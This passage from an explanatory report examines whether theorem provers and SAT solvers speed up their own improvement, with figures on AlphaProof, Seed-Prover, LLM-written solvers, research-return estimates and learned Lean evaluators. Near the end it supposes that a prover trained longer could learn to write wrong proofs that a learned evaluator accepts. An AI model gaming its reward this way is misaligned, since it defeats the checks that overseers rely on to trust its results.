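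The table compares this with ordinary search on 258 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads and 189 from the Putnam competition.

| Computation per problem | Method | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 TPU-hours | search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

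At the highest level, the olympiad problems alone took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the entire main loop. Each run starts from the general version of AlphaProof, so what the specialised copies learn doesn't accumulate across runs.

On the olympiad problems, the gain per doubling of computation fell slightly, from 1.5 points between the first two rows to 1.3 between the last two. On the Putnam problems, it rose from 0.9 to 3.2. This is the closest any of these loops comes to increasing returns, but it is weak evidence of acceleration because the first interval includes the switch from search to training. The second interval also used about nine times as much extra computation as the first, so the gain per TPU-day on the Putnam problems fell by about 80 per cent.

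Training on variants helped least in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. AlphaProof solved 13.5 per cent of the olympiad problems in this area by search and 20.3 per cent with 500 TPU-days of training. In number theory, its success rate rose from 61.3 to 75.7 per cent. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, where it was right a third of the time, compared with about four times in five in algebra. Poor practice problems may have held AlphaProof back, though combinatorics may also be harder to handle in Lean.

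The same pattern appeared at the 2024 olympiad. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem after two to three days of training on each, but it solved neither combinatorics problem. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal.

### Seed-Prover 1.5

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance model that learned to use tools as well as to write proofs. The model proves one lemma at a time, stores the lemmas Lean accepts, and can search Lean's library or run short programs. In training it received a reward of 1 for a complete proof and −1 for a failure.

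The developers started with published problem sets and textbooks that they had translated into Lean. They removed every problem that the initial model proved more than three times, and every problem that it couldn't prove at all. On the remaining problems, the model's success rate rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 90 per cent in just over 1,000 training steps. Its attempts also got shorter, with the average number of tool calls per attempt falling from about 15 to 10 and the average length from 28,000 tokens to 17,000.

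The gains carried over to other problems. On its own, the trained prover solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, whereas the previous version solved 331 with a more elaborate system and much more computation per problem. Combined with two other models that plan the proof, it solved 580. The published budgets cover the computation used to solve problems but not to train the prover, so we can't calculate how much it improved per unit of training computation.

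A success rate of 90 per cent also means that the model had little left to learn from the training problems. The version that did best on the test problems came from step 1,055 of about 1,200, which suggests that the last steps didn't help. The developers expect that collecting new data with the trained model would improve it further, but they left this for future work. Their results therefore cover one long round and don't show how much a second would add.

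### Plateaus and ceilings

A prover's score can stop rising because learning from its own proofs no longer improves it, or because the test has no suitable problems left. One way to tell the difference is to try another method on the same problems. If that method does much better, the plateau came from the first method rather than the test.

Kaliszyk and colleagues' prover clearly levelled off while solvable problems remained. It stalled at about half of its problems, although other automated provers, with more time and many strategies, had already solved them all. Expert iteration on LeanWorkbook also left solvable problems unsolved. It levelled off at 13.1 per cent, and self-play more than doubled that figure. The share of LeanWorkbook that can be proved is unknown, but it is probably below 100 per cent because some machine-translated statements are false.

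AlphaProof solved 97.7 per cent of the miniF2F test problems with 12 TPU-hours of search and 99.6 per cent after 500 TPU-days of training on variants. Almost nothing was left to solve, so these scores can't show whether the training was becoming more or less effective. AlphaProof had more room to improve on the 100 settled research conjectures from Formal Conjectures, where it solved 50 and Moalla and colleagues solved 78 with a general model.

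None of these runs shows percentage gains that rise from round to round. The 2018 experiment has the clearest record, and its gains shrank almost to nothing within five rounds. The newer systems improved for much longer, but they also had far more computation and many more problems, most of which people had originally written.

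## Whether better provers speed up the research behind them

Training a prover on its own proofs improves it without changing its design. A better prover could also speed up the design of its successor, by doing part of the work or by shortening the wait for results. How much further progress these gains would lead to depends partly on r, the returns to research.

### Estimates of r for software

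Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for five kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured output by how much less computation each version needed to play as well as earlier ones, counting every 99 Elo points gained as a doubling of efficiency. They measured input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the system Stockfish's developers use to try out proposed changes.

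Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, but this shortcut can mislead when λ is small, which means that extra effort at any one time adds little. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the full equation to 255 measurements, allowing for random fluctuations and for jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network. They found an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

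On that estimate, a chess program that did all its own research would improve more and more slowly. But the estimate is only a little more than one standard error from 1, so the data don't rule out acceleration. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case progress partly causes testing as well as resulting from it.

The other four fields have far less data. For each, Erdil and colleagues had a single measurement of output, the average rate at which efficiency doubled over a period of years. For input, they counted the people who had published on the subject, using a database of research papers called OpenAlex. In the table, the doubling times for authors follow from their rough estimates of r, which divide one growth rate by the other. (Linear programming is the search for the best plan within fixed limits, and reinforcement learning is learning by trial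 and reward.)

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Median r | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 8.3 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

One average rate can't determine all the constants in the equation, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference, starting with a wide range of possible values and narrowing it to fit the data. Before they added any data, their 90 per cent interval for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5, with a median of 1.

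Of the paper's medians for the four fields, only the one for SAT solvers is significantly above 1, because its whole 90 per cent interval lies above 1. Epoch AI, where the three researchers worked, mistakenly wrote in its summary of the paper that none of the four medians is significantly above 1.

### How far to trust the figure for SAT solvers

The interval for SAT solvers depends on both the equation and the data being right, and the data are weak. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time, which nobody measured, from the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years and the conclusion in the time-leap experiment's abstract that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. But that experiment counted solved problems rather than measuring efficiency.

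Only a large error in the assumed doubling time for solver efficiency would change the conclusion. The number of authors doubled every 8.3 years, so the rough estimate of r would fall to 1 only if solver efficiency also took 8.3 years to double, four times as long as assumed.

The choice of input matters more. Counting authors gives the same weight to someone who wrote one paper about an application as to someone who has worked on solvers for 20 years. It also leaves out engineers who don't publish, ideas from other fields and, most importantly, the computers developers use to test their solvers. If computing power were the only input and doubled every two years, r would be 1. If authors and computing power mattered equally, r would be about 1.6.

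More data would not necessarily solve this problem. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the equation to 66 years of figures for the whole US economy, with the number of researchers as the input and productivity as the output. They estimated an r of about 0.25, but the data couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Researcher numbers and productivity had both grown so steadily that almost any other steadily growing quantity would have fitted equally well.

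Suppose that the estimate for SAT solvers, an r of 3.54, is nevertheless right, that λ is 1, and that solvers have just taken two years to double in efficiency. If a team of constant size does the research, each doubling takes 22 per cent longer than the last, so the next two take about 2.4 and 3.0 years. If the solvers did all the research themselves, with the same r, the next two would take about 1.2 and 0.7 years, and under the equation their efficiency would become infinite about five years after the first doubling began.

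Real solvers are much closer to the case with a human team, because people do the research that improves them. A high r therefore means that human research on solvers has been productive. For solvers to accelerate their own progress, they would have to take over that research.

### Language models that rewrite SAT solvers

Language models can do some of this work. AutoSAT, an early system by Sun and colleagues, let a language model rewrite a few rules of thumb inside a simple solver. The modified solver beat MiniSat, a well-known older solver, on 12 of 19 sets of problems, but beat the leading solver, Kissat, on only four.

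In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave language models control of the whole program. Their system, SATLUTION, started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, the field's annual contest. In each cycle, one of Anthropic's Claude models planned a change and another wrote the code. The system then checked the new solver's answers, timed it on problems from the 2024 contest, and returned the results to the models.

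After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the best versions on the 2025 competition's problems, which the models had not used. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems, compared with 334 for the competition's winner and 331 for the runner-up. Yu and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, on hardware that also gave the winner and runner-up slightly higher scores than in the competition.

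According to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026), the developers of the 2025 winner had also used language models to improve an existing solver. The SATLUTION paper's description of the winners as human-designed is therefore not quite right. SATLUTION's lead of 13 problems measures the difference between two ways of using language models, and understates what the models had contributed to the field by then.

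Returns diminished over the 70 cycles. Most of the easy gains came in the first five to ten cycles, when the models combined the strengths of the five original solvers. The solver then improved more slowly and needed about 50 cycles to overtake the 2025 winner on the 2024 problems. The models could also revise the written rules that guided their work, which is a small feedback loop. But models that had only rules they wrote themselves did consistently worse than models that began with rules written by people.

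Green and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write a new solver from scratch for each of 189 families, which are groups of formulas with the same origin. They gave the model 80 per cent of the formulas in each family and kept the rest for testing. They scored each solver by its average time per formula, counting a failure as 20 minutes, twice the time limit.

The specialised solvers did better on 121 of the 189 families than the best of four recent competition winners for each family. Their scores were better by a factor of 12 on average, or 5 after including the time needed to check their answers. Each specialised solver cost about $37 and took an hour and a half to produce.

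Many of these gains came from recognising which problem a formula encoded. In one family, every formula encodes the claim that a number of rooks can stand on a chessboard without sharing a row. The specialised solver works out the number of rooks and rows from the formula, then shows that there are more rooks than rows. This is the pigeonhole principle again, and the proof is short because the solver is allowed to use a proof system that can count.

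Green and colleagues found that the specialised solvers contained no new algorithms. The model had chosen among published methods and fitted them to the family of formulas. This is useful work that people had seldom thought worth doing for a single family. But it relies on earlier researchers' ideas, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly such models could add new ones.

Competitions provide a more independent test. Green and colleagues combined over a hundred early versions of their specialised solvers into a general one, which they report won what they call the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) names a different program, satsuma-iter+kissat, as the overall winner of the main contest, with 276 problems solved. The organisers now expect entries of this kind, since the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists separate subcategories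 for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers.

The same thing is happening with SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to statements about numbers and other kinds of data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, used language models to adjust the settings of cvc5, an established solver. The tuned versions solved more unseen problems in ten of the 13 divisions they tested from the 2026 competition, and the average gain across all 13 was 7.8 per cent.

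*Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) describes a new SMT solver for linear arithmetic that a language model wrote in about a month. In its developers' tests, it solved more problems than the winner of the corresponding part of the 2026 competition. The developers can't rule out that the model reproduced code from existing solvers, because they don't know what was in its training data.

### What the solver contributes to the loop

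In all these projects, a general-purpose language model made the improvements. The solver's own speed matters mainly during testing, when it affects how long it takes to check whether the model's latest change worked.

Green and colleagues report that the language model accounted for 27 per cent of the time and 91 per cent of the cost, and testing accounted for the rest. By the bottleneck formula, a project would finish 1.6 times as fast if all the tests ran twice as fast, and 3.7 times as fast if they took no time. Faster tests would reduce the cost by at most 9 per cent.

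So a faster solver can help produce a better one sooner. But the help doesn't carry over between projects, because the model writes every specialised solver from scratch and most of them reject formulas from other families. A solver for rook problems, for example, can't shorten the tests of a solver for circuits. Only 27 of the 189 solvers attempted formulas from more than half of the other families.

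SATLUTION builds each version on earlier ones, but it gains little from solving test problems faster. It had 800 machines and 400 test problems, so it could run every problem at once. A round of testing therefore takes as long as the slowest problem. If even one problem goes unsolved, the round takes the full time limit, however quickly the solver finishes the others.

AI companies improved the language models, so any acceleration the models cause in SAT solving comes from outside the field. It would be self-acceleration only if better solvers also led to better language models, and none of these experiments tests that.

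A high r matters here because it makes outside help more valuable. If r is 3.54, doubling the total research ever done on SAT solvers would make them nearly 12 times as efficient. People alone might take decades to do that much research, but language models could do it much sooner. Solvers could then improve very quickly for a time without contributing to their own design.

### Solvers that help to design chips

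Chips offer a longer loop. Engineers use SAT solvers to check designs, and solvers run faster on better chips.

One common task is circuit equivalence checking. When engineers rearrange a circuit to save power or space, they need to know that it still does the same thing. They write a formula that can be true only if some input makes the two circuits give different outputs. If the solver proves that nothing can make the formula true, the circuits are equivalent.

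Green and colleagues tried their specialised solvers in five working systems. In the two that check circuits, the specialised solvers beat the systems' own tools on previously unseen circuits, even counting the time needed to check proofs, a step the existing tools skipped. They did not beat the existing tools in the other three systems, which verify software or work out which versions of software packages are compatible. Those systems already had advantages that the specialised solvers lacked. For example, some reuse work from one formula in the next, and the package manager Conda has a faster method that avoids SAT altogether.

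People have also built solvers for this purpose by hand. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes GipSAT, a small solver that exploits the structure of formulas produced by one hardware verification method.

These improvements speed up only one step in designing a chip, and a factory still has to make it. The new chip would also speed up every other program that runs on it, so solver research would get very little of the benefit.

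Sometimes one prover directly improves another. Kovács (2026), in *SAT in Saturation*, describes how a SAT solver helps the prover Vampire discard redundant statements. If Vampire has already derived that everyone has a ticket, it doesn't need the statement that Ann has one. Finding such statements among many others is a search problem, and encoding it as a formula for a SAT solver made the search more efficient. A better SAT solver can therefore make Vampire better, but people noticed the opportunity and wrote the encoding, and nothing in this arrangement improves the SAT solver in return.

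### A learned substitute for Lean's checks

The clearest case of provers speeding up the development of other provers is in training. When a language-model prover is trained by reinforcement learning, training has to pause while Lean checks the prover's attempts. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) measured this delay for a prover with 8 billion parameters in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*. Each training step produced 1,024 attempted proofs. Even with 64 copies of Lean running in parallel, checking them took about 420 seconds of a 1,050-second step, while expensive graphics processors stood idle.

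Milikic and colleagues trained language models to predict Lean's output. They collected 4.84 million Lean programs, many of them written by earlier provers or by a model trained on such proofs, and recorded whether Lean accepted each one. One model quickly predicts whether Lean will accept a proof. Another writes out the proof state it predicts after each step and stops at the first error it predicts. The combined evaluator accepts a proof only if both models do.

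The evaluator gave the same verdict as Lean on 87.8 per cent of 68,932 proofs from three public provers. It accepted 97 per cent of the valid proofs, but these figures imply that about one in five of the proofs it accepted was wrong. It therefore cannot replace Lean for checking whether a theorem is true, though training can tolerate some wrong rewards as long as the right ones outweigh them.

In the new arrangement, Lean and the evaluator start at the same time. When the evaluator finishes, after 90 seconds on average, the program keeps every result Lean has returned and uses predictions for the rest. Scoring takes 330 seconds less, which shortens the whole step by about 31 per cent, so a laboratory can run nearly one and a half times as many steps in the same time.

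The faster method produced a prover of similar quality. After one pass through the training problems, the prover solved 62.2 per cent of miniF2F with a single attempt, compared with 62.4 per cent when it learned from Lean alone. With 32 attempts, it solved 72.4 per cent, compared with 71.3 per cent. Milikic and colleagues also tried giving Lean only 13 seconds per proof, which cut scoring to the same 90 seconds. That prover did worse on both measures, so the predictions were useful.

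This is a real feedback loop, in which the output of earlier provers helped train a tool that speeds up the training of later ones. But as with the compiler that translates itself, the remaining gain is limited. Scoring now takes 90 seconds of a 720-second step, so even a perfect evaluator that took no time could shorten the step by only another 12.5 per cent. The rest of the step, which includes writing the proofs and updating the network, takes as long as before. Milikic and colleagues also chose the problem, designed the evaluator and decided how to combine it with Lean, none of which the prover they trained can do.

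The experiment also covers only one pass through the problems. A prover that trained for longer might learn to write incorrect proofs that the evaluator accepts. The laboratory would then have to retrain the evaluator on new results from Lean, which would use up some of the time saved.

### Estimates for AI research as a whole

Systems that can write code and plan experiments do much more of their own research than provers do, so they are better candidates for self-acceleration. Forethought's estimate of r for AI software has a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for anything from a marked slowdown to explosive acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate and the judgment are compatible because r describes what would happen if AI systems did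 all the research, and people still do much of it.

Estimates like these leave out the computing power that experiments need. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more demanding ideas. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in computing power adds two-thirds of a per cent to research output, and a 1 per cent increase in thinking adds one-third. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, growth then accelerates only if r is above 3. Of the medians in the table, only the one for SAT solvers is that high. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, and computing power is still fixed, growth doesn't accelerate at any value of r.

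Further analysis of historical data is unlikely to settle the matter. Ideas passed freely between fields, and researchers, computing power and data grew together, so the data can't show what would happen if only one of the three increased. The equation also puts no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, some experiments have to finish before others can begin.

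Experiments could separate these causes. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. It could also test whether ideas that work in small systems still work in large ones. If they do, a shortage of computing power matters less.

SAT solvers are well suited to such experiments because tests take little compute and a program can check the answers. In the runs by Green and colleagues, the model's first attempt at a specialised solver cost about $11 on average and improved on the existing solvers by a factor of 1.7. By the end of a run, the average cost had risen to $37 and the factor to 4.4. By a crude calculation, each doubling of spending after the first attempt brought about three-quarters of a doubling in performance, close to the r of 0.83 for Stockfish. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the Stockfish figure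 covers about a decade of work on one program, whereas these runs lasted an hour and a half and the model could draw on sixty years of published methods.
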